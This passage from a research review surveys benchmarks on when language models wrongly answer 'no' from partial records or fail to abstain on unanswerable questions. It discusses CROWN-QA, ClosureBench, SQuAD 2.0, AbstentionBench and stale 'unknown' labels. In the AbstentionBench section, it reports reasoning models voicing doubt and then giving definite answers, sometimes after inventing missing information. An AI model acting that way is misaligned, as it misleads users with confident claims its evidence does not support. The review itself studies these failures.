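The default prompt doesn't explain what "certified-negative" means, so some of the over-closure may come from the unfamiliar label. To test this, the researchers tried a prompt that tells the model to answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. They then added further instructions to it. In one alternative, the model had to write out the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence before judging whether one contained the other. Each cell below gives over-closure first, then under-closure.

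| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule stated | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, with "unknown" if uncertain | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
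| Both scopes written out | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |

Stating the rule clearly helps, and asking for reasoning usually helps more. With both, Haiku got 79.8% of pairs right. The instructions that sound most cautious did less well. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when uncertain halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. Asking it to review its first answer shifted its errors further in the same direction, while the same request made Gemma answer "no" more often. An organisation that adds "if in doubt, say you don't know" to its prompt may therefore trade one error for the other without noticing, especially if it tests the assistant only on questions where "unknown" is correct.

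None of these prompts solved the implicit cases. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, all three models got both versions right in at least 94% of the L1 and L2 pairs that involved a partial source. On L3, the figures were 8.7% for Qwen, 15.1% for Haiku and 6.4% for Gemma. The models could therefore apply the rule when the text stated the source's coverage, but they rarely inferred it from the kind of source. The highest score on partial L3 sources under any of the seven prompts was 57.7%, from Qwen after its second look. But Qwen's score on the complete versions fell to 53.8%, and it got both versions right in only 14.4% of pairs, so the high score came mostly from answering "unknown" more often. Gemma never answered "unknown" to a partial L3 source under five of the seven prompts, including the one with an instruction to do so when uncertain.

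Asking Qwen and Haiku to reason before writing out the two scopes lowered their accuracy on partial L4 sources by 29.8 and 37.2 points, respectively. These examples mention a complete source as a distraction, and longer reasoning may give a model more chances to rely on it. Gemma's accuracy on the same examples, however, rose by 19.9 points.

The written-out scopes give some idea of where the errors begin. For the manager's question, the model would have to write that the question covers fire-safety training at any site and date, then that the register covers Leeds since January 2021, and then decide whether that coverage is sufficient. The researchers checked each wrong response in that order and recorded the first mistake. The first mistake was in the description of the evidence in 50.1% of Qwen's errors, 45.4% of Haiku's and 72.0% of Gemma's. About a quarter of each model's errors began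 earlier, with the scope of the question. Haiku described both scopes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion in 30.7% of its errors, while Gemma almost never did this. The scopes the models wrote may not match the computation behind their answers.

### Conference proceedings and drug labels

The researchers built 533 sets of three examples to test whether the pattern holds for real text. They drew the text from US drug labels and from conference proceedings in the ACL Anthology, a library of language-technology papers. For the proceedings, each question covers two collections of papers, and the evidence is either the full list of titles from both, the full list from one, or a selection from both. Only the full list from both justifies answering "no". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

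| Model and prompt | Both lists in full | One list in full | A selection from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no rule | 35.0% | 93.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Haiku, no rule | 62.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100.0% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemma, no rule | 97.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 100.0% | 93.6% | 3.4% |

Partial evidence again caused the most over-closure. Across three models and five prompts, models did clearly worse on a selection than on one full list in 12 of the 15 combinations, and better in none. Qwen answered "no" too often on the invented records, but on real proceedings it answered "unknown" to most questions whose correct answer was "no". With the rule stated and no reasoning, it answered "unknown" to every proceedings question. A single over-closure rate therefore can't describe a model in general,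 and a company would have to measure its own assistant on its own documents.

The drug-label questions ask whether the section on warnings and precautions contains an exact phrase, such as "Impaired Renal Function" for atropine. The evidence is the whole section, one numbered subsection, or the label's Highlights, which carry a notice that they do not include everything a prescriber needs. With the rule and reasoning, all three models answered correctly at least 94% of the time on the full section and every time on the subsection. On the Highlights, scores ranged from 85.0% for Haiku to 100% for Gemma. The notice probably explains much of the difference from the results on the proceedings, where nothing so explicit marks the selection as incomplete. A "no" means only that the section lacks those words, so a doctor couldn't conclude from it that atropine is safe for someone with kidney disease.

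### When the prompt states the rule

ClosureBench, by Belardinelli and colleagues, does not require models to judge coverage. It presents 320 short scenarios, from areas such as hospital access, procurement and robotics, under each of the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world assumptions. The resulting 960 questions have the answers "true", "false" and "unknown".

In one scenario, the prompt contains one fact and one rule. The fact is that a piece of software called Service F passed its unit tests. The rule is that a service may deploy to production if it passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The prompt has no information about whether Service F has approval, and the question is whether it may deploy.

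The model should first apply the rule. Without approval on record the rule doesn't produce permission, so "true" is out. No fact explicitly denies permission either. The answer then depends on the assumption that the prompt sets:

- Under the open-world assumption, permission is unknown.
- Under the closed-world assumption, it is false.
- Under the local closed-world assumption, the prompt lists "has deployment approval" and "may deploy" as complete. Permission is on the list, so it is false.

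The typical mistake is to answer "unknown" in the third case. That would be correct if the list contained only "has deployment approval", because Service F would then definitely lack approval but might have permission on some ground that the prompt doesn't mention.

Most of a model's score can come from questions whose answers don't depend on the assumption. In 128 of the 320 scenarios, which supply 384 of the 960 questions, the facts settle the answer under every assumption. In the other 192 scenarios, which supply 576 questions, the answer changes with the assumption. A model that always treats a missing fact as false gets the 384 settled questions right, along with the 192 closed-world questions from the other scenarios. It also gets 96 of the local-assumption questions right, because in those scenarios the relevant property is on the complete list. Its total is 672 out of 960, or 70%.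 A model that always answers "unknown" when a fact is missing gets the same total, because it is right on the settled questions, the 192 open-world questions and the other 96 local ones.

Neither fixed policy gets all three versions of a changing scenario right, because one version needs "unknown" and another needs "false". Belardinelli and colleagues therefore report core switch accuracy, the share of the 192 changing scenarios in which a model answers all three versions correctly, and both policies score 0% on it. A model that followed the open-world and closed-world rules perfectly but ignored the list of complete properties, always answering "unknown" under the local assumption, would score 90% overall but 50% on core switch accuracy.

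The table gives averages over three runs. The last two columns show accuracy under the local assumption. The first of the two covers questions where the prompt lists the relevant property as complete, so the correct answer is "false", and the second covers questions where it doesn't, so the correct answer is "unknown".

| Model | Overall | Core switch | Property complete | Property not complete |
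|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100.00% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100.00% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100.00% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100.00% |

Scout scored 71.18%, barely more than it could have scored by ignoring the assumptions. The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium never answered "false" under the local assumption when they should have answered "unknown", but they missed between 38% and 50% of the cases where "false" was correct, so their errors were almost all under-closure. Scout and Mistral Small made both kinds of error.

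Maverick nearly solves the test, which is good evidence that the questions are clear. Maverick is a 2025 model, yet it beat DeepSeek and Mistral models from 2026, so newer models are not necessarily better at this. A model's score can also change with temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. When Belardinelli and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, DeepSeek Pro's core switch accuracy fell from 77% to 61%, although its overall accuracy fell only three points.

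### Acting, choosing a source and revising

Belardinelli and colleagues also turned the scenarios into small decisions in a task called Ask/Act. The model should approve a request if the statement is true, deny it if false, and ask for more information if unknown. When a complete source justified a denial, Mistral Medium asked for more information 23% of the time and Scout 46%, while Maverick never did. At the company, an assistant that made this mistake would still ask for Dana's certificate after a complete register had shown that she didn't have one. That is less harmful than clearing an untrained person to work, but somebody has to answer the unnecessary request.

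SourceScope divides the evidence between two sources, one complete for certain properties and one partial. The model has to give the answer, name the source that supports it, and classify the missing fact correctly. DeepSeek Flash treated a gap in a partial source as proof of "false" in 29.7% of cases, though it never made this kind of mistake in the base test. DeepSeek Pro never did this, but 14.5% of the time it failed to conclude "false" from a gap in a complete source. Mistral Medium gave the right answer 92% of the time but got all three parts right only 79% of the time. If the manager checks only the final answer, she will miss many of these errors. An assistant that credits the wrong source may also give a wrong answer the next time the two sources differ.

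ClosureShift consists of 100 three-turn conversations. In the first turn no property is listed as complete, in the second all of them are, and in the third a shorter list replaces the full one. In half of the conversations the shorter list still includes the relevant property, so the answer should stay "false". Every model handled the other changes almost perfectly, but Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of the cases where it should have stayed with "false", Mistral Small in 79% and Mistral Medium in 33%. These three models seem to have treated any reduction in coverage as a reason for doubt. Suppose the personnel department first describes the register as complete for the whole company, then corrects this to "complete for Leeds since 2021". If the manager asked only about training at Leeds since 2021, the correction shouldn't change the answer she gets.

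### Why the errors point in opposite directions

CROWN-QA mainly finds over-closure, and ClosureBench mainly finds under-closure. The most likely reason is that a model must often infer coverage in CROWN-QA, whereas ClosureBench states it. In CROWN-QA, a model that fails to infer that a digest is selective has only the item's absence to go on, and it answers "no". In ClosureBench, the prompt names the properties whose records are complete, but the model must still apply the rule that makes a missing fact false. A model that skips this step answers "unknown".

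CROWN-QA's results fit this explanation, since over-closure on partial sources almost disappeared for Haiku when the text stated the coverage and the prompt stated the rule. But the two benchmarks are hard to compare directly because they have no model in common, and one uses ordinary sentences while the other uses something close to formal logic.

Different models can make opposite errors on the same task. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models access to real databases and asked whether the data supported a claim, contradicted it, or held too little information. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 32% of the claims that the data couldn't settle, but 98% of its "not enough info" answers were correct. Qwen3 8B recognised 94% of those claims, but fewer than half of its "not enough info" answers were correct. Many of the claims concerned things the database had no column for,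 such as homeschooling in a table of school enrolments, which is a different kind of gap from a missing row.

Where the coverage statement appears also matters. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes an office agent whose search tools return at most five results, a limit stated in the tool's description but not beside the results. When a search returned five calendar events, the model treated them as the full list and stopped searching. A note in a manual that the register starts in 2021 could fail in the same way.

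### Stronger models and messier records

Neither benchmark included any of the strongest models available in 2026. The closest results on stronger models come from *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can follow a stated reading of "not". Suppose the notes on a course imply that Priya attended if Sam did not, and that Sam attended if Priya did not. Two outcomes are consistent with this, one in which Priya attended and one in which Sam did. Whether to answer that Priya attended depends on the reading of "not". The answer is "yes" if her attendance in one consistent outcome is enough, and "no" if she must have attended in all of them. A third reading leaves the answer undefined. Under Clark's negation as failure, the search for a proof loops forever.

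Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 questions of this sort correctly when the prompt specified the reading. Three open-weight models scored between 31% and 74% across models and readings, and changed their answers in more than half of the cases when Bao and colleagues only reordered the rules. OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect except on the undefined cases, where it scored 81%. Its typical error was to identify the loop as undefined but still answer "no". When the prompt specified no reading, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers to all 120 questions, giving a definite answer only when every consistent outcome agreed.

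This suggests that the strongest models would also do well on ClosureBench, where the rule is explicit too. However, the puzzles were all the same size, and they provide little evidence about CROWN-QA's harder problem because none of them requires a model to detect that a source is incomplete.

There is some evidence that newer agents check for records they haven't seen. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents about to cancel a booking or delete a folder. When a search displayed one matching record and included a second only in the count, most of 36 earlier agents acted on the displayed record. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record, and then never went ahead with the action. Without a clue such as the count, a better model doesn't help. Zhao and colleagues show that if a lookup returns the same output for one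 record as for two, any agent will act without asking equally often in both cases. Similarly, if a complete register and a partial one produce identical prompts, no model can answer "no" to one and "unknown" to the other except by luck.

A strong model still makes mistakes when deciding whether a document contains an answer. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had a false-answer rate of 16% to 20% and an over-abstention rate of about 4% to 6%, depending on the examples in its prompt. This task is related to judging coverage but doesn't measure it.

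The benchmarks are also tidier than a company's files. ClosureBench uses templates, doesn't include natural paraphrases, and never has a model run a real search. It treats a property as complete for everyone or for no one, so it can't express "complete for Leeds since January 2021". CROWN-QA includes partial coverage of this kind, but its controlled examples are synthetic. Both assume that the description of coverage is correct, so neither tests whether a model would question a register described as complete but last updated in March, or what it would do if two departments disagreed about what the register covers.

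Ordinary software can do some of the work. When Bao and colleagues asked the open-weight models only to translate each puzzle into a logic program, and had a solver apply the rule, accuracy on 44 puzzles rose from 59% to 95% for Qwen2.5-coder, from 62% to 89% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49% to 74% for Llama 3. A company could do the same with its training register if it stored, as data, which sites and dates the register covers. The model would extract the site, course and period from the manager's question, and a few lines of code would check whether the register covers them.

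## Unanswerable from a given text and unanswerable by anyone

The questions in CROWN-QA and ClosureBench can be answered "no", but a question about who discovered a bacterium or what a treaty was called cannot. When the answer to such a question is missing, datasets usually label it "unanswerable", a word researchers have used for three different properties: the answer may be missing from the text supplied with the question, from the model's knowledge, or from all human knowledge.

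| Question | Text supplied | Is the answer in the text? | Does the model know it? | Does anyone know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who discovered *Y. pestis*, the plague bacterium? | A sentence about a 2011 study of the Black Death | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did Omar attend the fire-safety course on 4 May? | The register for that course | Yes | No | Yes |
| What will be the top-performing stock in ten years? | The same register | No | No | No |

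The plague question comes from *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). The accompanying sentence states that a variant of the bacterium caused the Black Death, but not who discovered the bacterium. Alexandre Yersin discovered it in 1894, and a current model can answer correctly without any source. The company's register is private, so no model can have learned in training whether Omar attended, but an assistant can read his row in the register. The stock question comes from *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023).

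Each property depends on something besides the question:

missing from the text = a relation between a question and a text

unknown to the model = a relation between a question and a model

open = a relation between a question and a date

Normally, no text contains the answer to an open question and no model can supply it, because nobody could have written it down except by a lucky guess. But when one particular text lacks an answer, a model or a person may still be able to supply it. A dataset that stores only the question and the label "unanswerable" is therefore missing the information needed to interpret the label.

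### Questions that a paragraph almost answers

In the first version of SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University, every question had an answer in the paragraph that came with it. A system could score well by picking the phrase that best matched the question, without checking that the paragraph supported it. Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD 2.0 to defeat this shortcut.

"Know What You Don't Know: Unanswerable Questions for SQuAD" (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, for which paid crowdworkers wrote up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention things from the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The workers also saw some of the answerable questions from the original SQuAD, to encourage them to write in the same style. For example, one paragraph on US conservation law mentions a 1937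 treaty on whaling and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph doesn't give it, but a system looking for the name of a law near "1937" will find the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

The workers produced 53,775 questions of this kind. The best system the researchers tested scored an F1 of 66.3 on the new test, compared with 85.8 for the same design on the old one. People scored 89.5 on the new test. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and a system gets full marks for abstaining when a question is unanswerable. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, so 66.3 is less impressive than it looks. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer the worker had noted.

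The researchers also inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that the paragraph answered seven of them. In 21 others, the worker had swapped a name, number or date. For example, one paragraph gives the sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report, but the question asks for the projection in the fourth. Such questions can also arise without any intent to trick, as when a manager asks for the 2026 figures and the folder holds only the 2025 report. Another 24 questions resembled the one about *Y. pestis*, where the paragraph is on the right topic but doesn't contain the answer.

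Systems improved quickly. The 2021 review *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* reports a score of 83% for a system built on BERT, a 2018 language model, and trained on automatically generated unanswerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 then became useful mainly as training material and as part of larger tests.

### Searches that came back empty

Crowdworkers told to write unanswerable questions may not write the ones that real users ask. Natural Questions, a dataset from 2019, starts from real Google searches. Annotators received a search query with a Wikipedia page and looked for a passage that answered the query, then for a short answer within the passage. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva, 2024) reports that the annotators found no relevant passage for 50.5% of the questions. For another 14.7%, they found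 a passage but couldn't extract a straightforward answer. The dataset labels both groups unanswerable.

The second group is unanswerable only because of the form of answer the dataset accepts. For *CLAPNQ*, Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues (2025) took questions that had a passage but no short answer and asked annotators to write answers of two or three sentences. The question "what is the story of call of duty zombie" can't be answered in a few words, but the annotators could answer it in a few lines from the same passage.

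CLAPNQ also needed questions without an answer, and it took them from the Natural Questions examples that had no relevant passage. In the development set, five annotators had examined each question, and Rosenthal and colleagues kept only those for which all five had found nothing. In the training set, only one annotator had looked, so a single oversight is enough to create a false label. Because none of these questions came with a passage, the researchers picked one at random from the question's Wikipedia page. The label therefore means only that this passage doesn't answer the question, and the answer may still be elsewhere on Wikipedia.

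The label "unanswerable" applies to a question and a passage together. *AbstentionBench* considered using a version of Natural Questions that treats some questions as unanswerable from the supplied text, but left it out because many of its questions could be answered without any text.

*PeerQA* (2025) keeps the same answerability labels whether a model receives a full paper or only passages from it. Its questions come from peer reviews of scientific papers, and its answerability test has 383 questions that the paper answers and 112 that it does not. With the full paper, a small Llama 3 model recognised 56% of the answerable questions and 57% of the unanswerable ones. With ten retrieved passages instead, the figures were 40% and 74%. If those passages omit the answer, "unanswerable" is correct for the text that the model received but is scored as an error. Omitted answers can't explain all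 of the model's mistakes, because it also called 55% of the answerable questions unanswerable when it received exactly the passages that contain the answers.

### From 98% to 1% and back

A model can learn to abstain only if its training includes questions with passages that don't answer them. The easiest way to make such examples is to attach a random passage to each question. Researchers who tried this in 2022 found that their models abstained correctly about 99% of the time. Abdumalikov and colleagues suspected that the models had only learned to notice when a passage was on a different topic from the question. That would not help with search results, which are usually on topic.

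Researchers trained T5-XL, a language model from 2020, with random passages and then tested it on two harder kinds written by ChatGPT. The first kind covers the question's topic but omits the answer. For "Who is the actor who plays King Joffrey?", the passage praises the actor's performance without naming him. The second kind names the actor, Jack Gleeson, and describes him walking through Dublin, but doesn't mention the role. The table shows how often the model abstained, which was the correct response in every case.

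| Training data | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages only | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| SQuAD 2.0 pairs added | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Adding the unanswerable pairs from SQuAD 2.0 to the training data almost completely fixed the problem, which suggests that the model learned something from the crowdworkers' near misses that it had not learned from random passages. But all the passages in this test lack the answer, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. In addition, ChatGPT wrote every hard passage from a few fixed prompts, and these passages vary much less than real search results.

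A passage can contain the correct answer without showing that it is correct. In a further experiment, ChatGPT wrote passages that discussed the question and then mentioned the correct name without connecting the two. A model without suitable training gave that name 70.7% of the time and abstained 0.4% of the time. A grader that compares only the final answer with the reference would mark those answers as correct.

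Other results suggest that training on near misses doesn't help with every task. *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation* (2024) added SQuAD 2.0 data to the training data of a classifier for conversational search. Accuracy on single sentences rose from 75.2% to 77.9%, but a classifier trained without that data gave the best results on whole ranked lists. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) tested search over tables with nearly identical subjects and layouts, where only one table could answer the question. Search models often found the right group of tables but not the right table within it. Training helped, but how much depended heavily on how closely the new data resembled the training data. Search tools therefore still have trouble with the failure that appeared in T5 in 2024, even though reading models can learn to avoid it on a particular kind of passage.

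### What a model has seen and what it can recall

Showing that a model doesn't know something is harder than showing that a paragraph doesn't contain it, because most developers don't publish their training data. Researchers usually infer a model's knowledge from its behaviour. The dataset in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) counts a question as unanswerable for a model unless the model answers it correctly on every attempt.

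Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, checked this test against Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model whose training data is public. They took trivia questions with known answers and searched the training data for each one:

1. Find the documents that contain both the names in the question and an accepted answer.
2. Ask another model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether any of the first 100 documents is sufficient to answer the question.
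3. If none is, search again by meaning and have Llama check the ten closest passages.
4. Label the question "answerable" if any document passes, and "unanswerable" otherwise.

By this standard, 94.7% of the questions that the consistency test labelled unanswerable were answerable. The researchers conclude that the test detects inconsistency rather than a lack of knowledge.

The figure is less striking given the makeup of the test set, which has 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones, so 94.7% are answerable. Picking questions at random would produce the same figure, so its size mostly reflects how much popular trivia the training data covers. If the result comes from this set, the consistency test was no better than random selection at finding questions missing from the training data. The labels may also lean towards "answerable". Llama agreed with human annotators on 82.8%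 of the documents they checked, and one mistaken "yes" among as many as 100 documents is enough to label an unanswerable question "answerable".

Whether the consistency test mislabelled these questions depends on what it means for a model to know something. With an ordinary prompt, Pythia gave an exactly matching answer to only 31.3% of the questions answerable from its training data. Kusuma and colleagues treat the answers to the rest as knowledge that the model has but fails to express. By the definition of model memory, most of them aren't knowledge. The safety manager would probably agree, since a document that the model processed once and cannot recall is no use to her.

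The researchers' distinction is more useful for choosing a fix. If the answer is in the training data, a system can look it up there. Kusuma and colleagues built one that searches the training data for each question, answers from the first sufficient document, and abstains if there is none. With some additional training, it answered 54.9% of the answerable questions correctly, and 62.8% of the answers it gave were right, up from 30.3% for the ordinary prompt. If the fact isn't in the training data, the search finds nothing and the assistant needs another source. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which case applied, because Pythia gave its answers nearly the same probabilities whether or not the questions were answerable.

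A label of this kind applies to one model. A question that Pythia cannot answer may be easy for a larger model, or for the same design trained on newer text. Even for Pythia, the study covers only facts stated in a single document, not answers that a model could work out by combining several.

### Questions without a known answer

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, objected that questions like those in SQuAD 2.0 could become answerable if someone supplied more text, so they looked for questions that more text would not settle. They collected 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and gave them to three analysts, who worked separately and could use search engines. The SelfAware dataset combines the 1,032 questions that all three judged unanswerable with 2,337 answerable ones.

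Amayuelas and colleagues built a larger set, Known-Unknown Questions, by asking crowdworkers to write questions and explain why the answers were unknown. It has 3,437 unknown questions in six categories, plus a similar number of known ones. The six categories fall into three kinds that call for different responses:

| Kind | Example from the dataset | What could settle it | Categories and number of questions |
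|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? | Research | Unsolved problem, 437 |
| Unknowable when asked | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? | Time, for a forecast; probably nothing, for a counterfactual | Future, 659; counterfactual, 568 |
| Ill-posed | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? | A better question | Ambiguous, 577; false assumption, 520; controversial, 676 |

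The first two rows contain the open questions. By this grouping, just over half of the dataset's "unknown" questions are ill-posed, and about one in eight is an unsolved problem. Some questions are hard to classify. "How do you describe happiness?", from the controversial category, could be a request for an opinion or a question for psychologists.

SelfAware has the same mixture. When Yin and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 questions, 25% lacked scientific consensus, 15% concerned an imagined future, 27% were matters of personal preference, 23% were philosophical and 10% had "too many variables". In one question from the last group, John earned 6 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars weeding, and the model has to say how long the money would last if he spent 3 or 5 dollars a week. This is answerable, since his 24 dollars would last eight weeks at the lower rate and just under five at the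 higher. A model that does the arithmetic is more helpful than one that calls the question unanswerable, but under the dataset's labels the second response is correct.

Both datasets score a model by comparing its response with stock phrases that express uncertainty. The list that Kusuma and colleagues adapted from SelfAware includes both "I don't know" and "There is no definitive answer", so this method, like the grader in *AbstentionBench*, doesn't distinguish an answer the model doesn't know from one that nobody knows.

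The published scores are also old. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a sample of 100 SelfAware questions, while two volunteers, given half an hour to answer 100 questions, averaged 84.9%. GPT-4 scored 76.2% on Known-Unknown Questions. The volunteers' result suggests that people don't fully agree with the labels, even though the three analysts were unanimous. A model that scored in the nineties would therefore not necessarily be better than a careful reader at recognising open questions.

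### One benchmark for all of them

*AbstentionBench*, which researchers at Meta published in June 2025, combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted the datasets into six scenarios, which correspond fairly well to the properties described above:

| Scenario | Example of a source dataset | Why the model should abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | SQuAD 2.0 | The text lacks the answer |
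| Stale | FreshQA, on current events | The model's knowledge is out of date |
| Answer unknown | Unsolved problems from Known-Unknown Questions | Nobody has the answer |
| Underspecified intent, false premise, subjective | Ambiguous questions from the same set | The question is ill-posed |

The researchers left out SelfAware because its questions cover several scenarios and aren't labelled by scenario. They also dropped counterfactual questions, since speculation is a reasonable response to "what would have happened if". The categories they kept are still imperfect, as "Answer unknown" includes some requests that can't be fulfilled because the model is text-only, not because of a gap in human knowledge.

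The researchers also edited existing tests to produce questions with missing context. They deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, so that a model might have to work out a total without the figures. They did something similar with MediQ, a set of medical questions, by removing the information about the patient.

They tested 20 models and mainly measured recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which a model abstained. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average, 71%, followed by GPT-4o with 69%. Model size made little difference, with Llama 3.1 scoring 66% at 8 billion parameters and 68% at 405 billion.

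Models were nearly perfect on Known Unknowns, a small older set of questions on topics such as future events and unsolved problems, but several scored close to zero on MediQ. The averages hide this difference, which is the most useful result for a grounded assistant. Models could recognise a famous open question but often failed to notice that the prompt lacked the patient's details. An assistant that reads company documents needs to notice when information is missing. Known Unknowns has only 46 questions, though, and has been public since 2022, so models may have learned some of them in training.

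Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them:

| Model | Accuracy when it should answer | Recall when it should abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |

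The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found signs inside reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable, even when their answers did not indicate this. *AbstentionBench* suggests that training may be responsible, because it rewards correct final answers and so encourages models to answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved recall for both types of model.

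These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and only two of the comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning. They therefore don't show that the reasoning models of late 2026 abstain less than other models. An automated grader decided which responses counted as abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a drop of 28 points, but not to separate GPT-4o from Qwen.

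### "Nobody knows" needs a date

In a table of kinds of knowledge, Amayuelas and colleagues give "How does gravity work?" as one example of something people neither knew nor wondered about, and add "(before it was discovered)". Every open question needs a similar note saying when it was open, because a label can quickly become wrong, as the matrix multiplication exponent shows.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications by the method taught in school. The exponent is the smallest power of n that any method can approach, and it can't be below 2, because the result has n² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts the history. From it one can reconstruct the correct answer to "What is the exponent?" at different times:

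| Date of the question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Unknown, between 2 and about 2.81 |
| 2024 | Unknown, between 2 and about 2.371 |
| 31 October 2026 | Unknown, between 2 and 2.25 |
| 1 December 2026 | 2.25, by OpenAI's proof of 24 November |

OpenAI released a matrix multiplication method with exponent 9/4 on 2 October 2026. Other researchers soon found their own proofs of the result, and Shpilka (2026) published an explanation, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, by the end of the month. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, with the value of the exponent formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that repeated the majority opinion before the proof would have been wrong. The right answer at that time was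 "unknown", but giving the known upper and lower bounds would have been more useful than a plain refusal.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

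Any dataset from 2023 that lists one of these problems as unsolved now penalises models for solving it correctly. Researchers still use such datasets. *Abstain-R1* (April 2026) evaluates models on SelfAware's unanswerable questions and reports only how often they refuse. If someone has answered one of those questions since 2023, a model that has learned the answer loses a point for giving it.

The "unanswerable" labels on the examples printed in the SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions papers still hold. Nobody has found out whether we are alone in the universe or established a physical theory that explains everything. But the papers include only a few examples from sets of more than a thousand and more than three thousand questions, and treating them as representative would be a form of over-closure. Someone would have to check the full lists to find the expired labels, starting with the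 437 unsolved problems.

It is easier to predict when forecasting questions will become answerable. Kusuma and colleagues mention the question of who will win the 2028 US presidential election, which will have an answer soon after the vote. SelfAware's question about the fastest form of transport in 2050 will also become answerable around that date. "What will be the top-performing stock in 10 years?" will not, because the ten years start again whenever someone asks. A dataset can keep that question indefinitely, as long as no one scores it as a question about 2033.

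*AbstentionBench* explicitly accounts for dates in one of its datasets by comparing the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA. If the correct answer to a question changed between them, the model should abstain. The October version predates some models' training cutoffs, and the December version is later than all of them. This works for the models originally tested, but a model trained in 2026 could have the new answers in its training data, and the benchmark would still treat abstention as correct. Labels for open questions could also include a date, such as "open on 1 May 2023", and the source used to check them, so that later researchers would know which labels to recheck.

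An assistant's claim that something is unknown can also be out of date. A model whose training ended in the summer of 2026 has learned from thousands of texts that the Riemann hypothesis is unproved. If it answers from memory in December that nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, it is reporting what was known several months earlier, however confident it is.

### Can a grounded assistant say that nobody knows?

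An assistant confined to its sources might seem unable ever to say that nobody can answer a question. A company's folder contains a tiny fraction of what people have written, and people know more than they have written. The lack of an answer in the folder would justify saying that nobody has one only if the folder contained every answer that anyone has found, and no folder does. If the safety manager asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and her files don't cover it, the assistant can report only that the files don't contain the answer.

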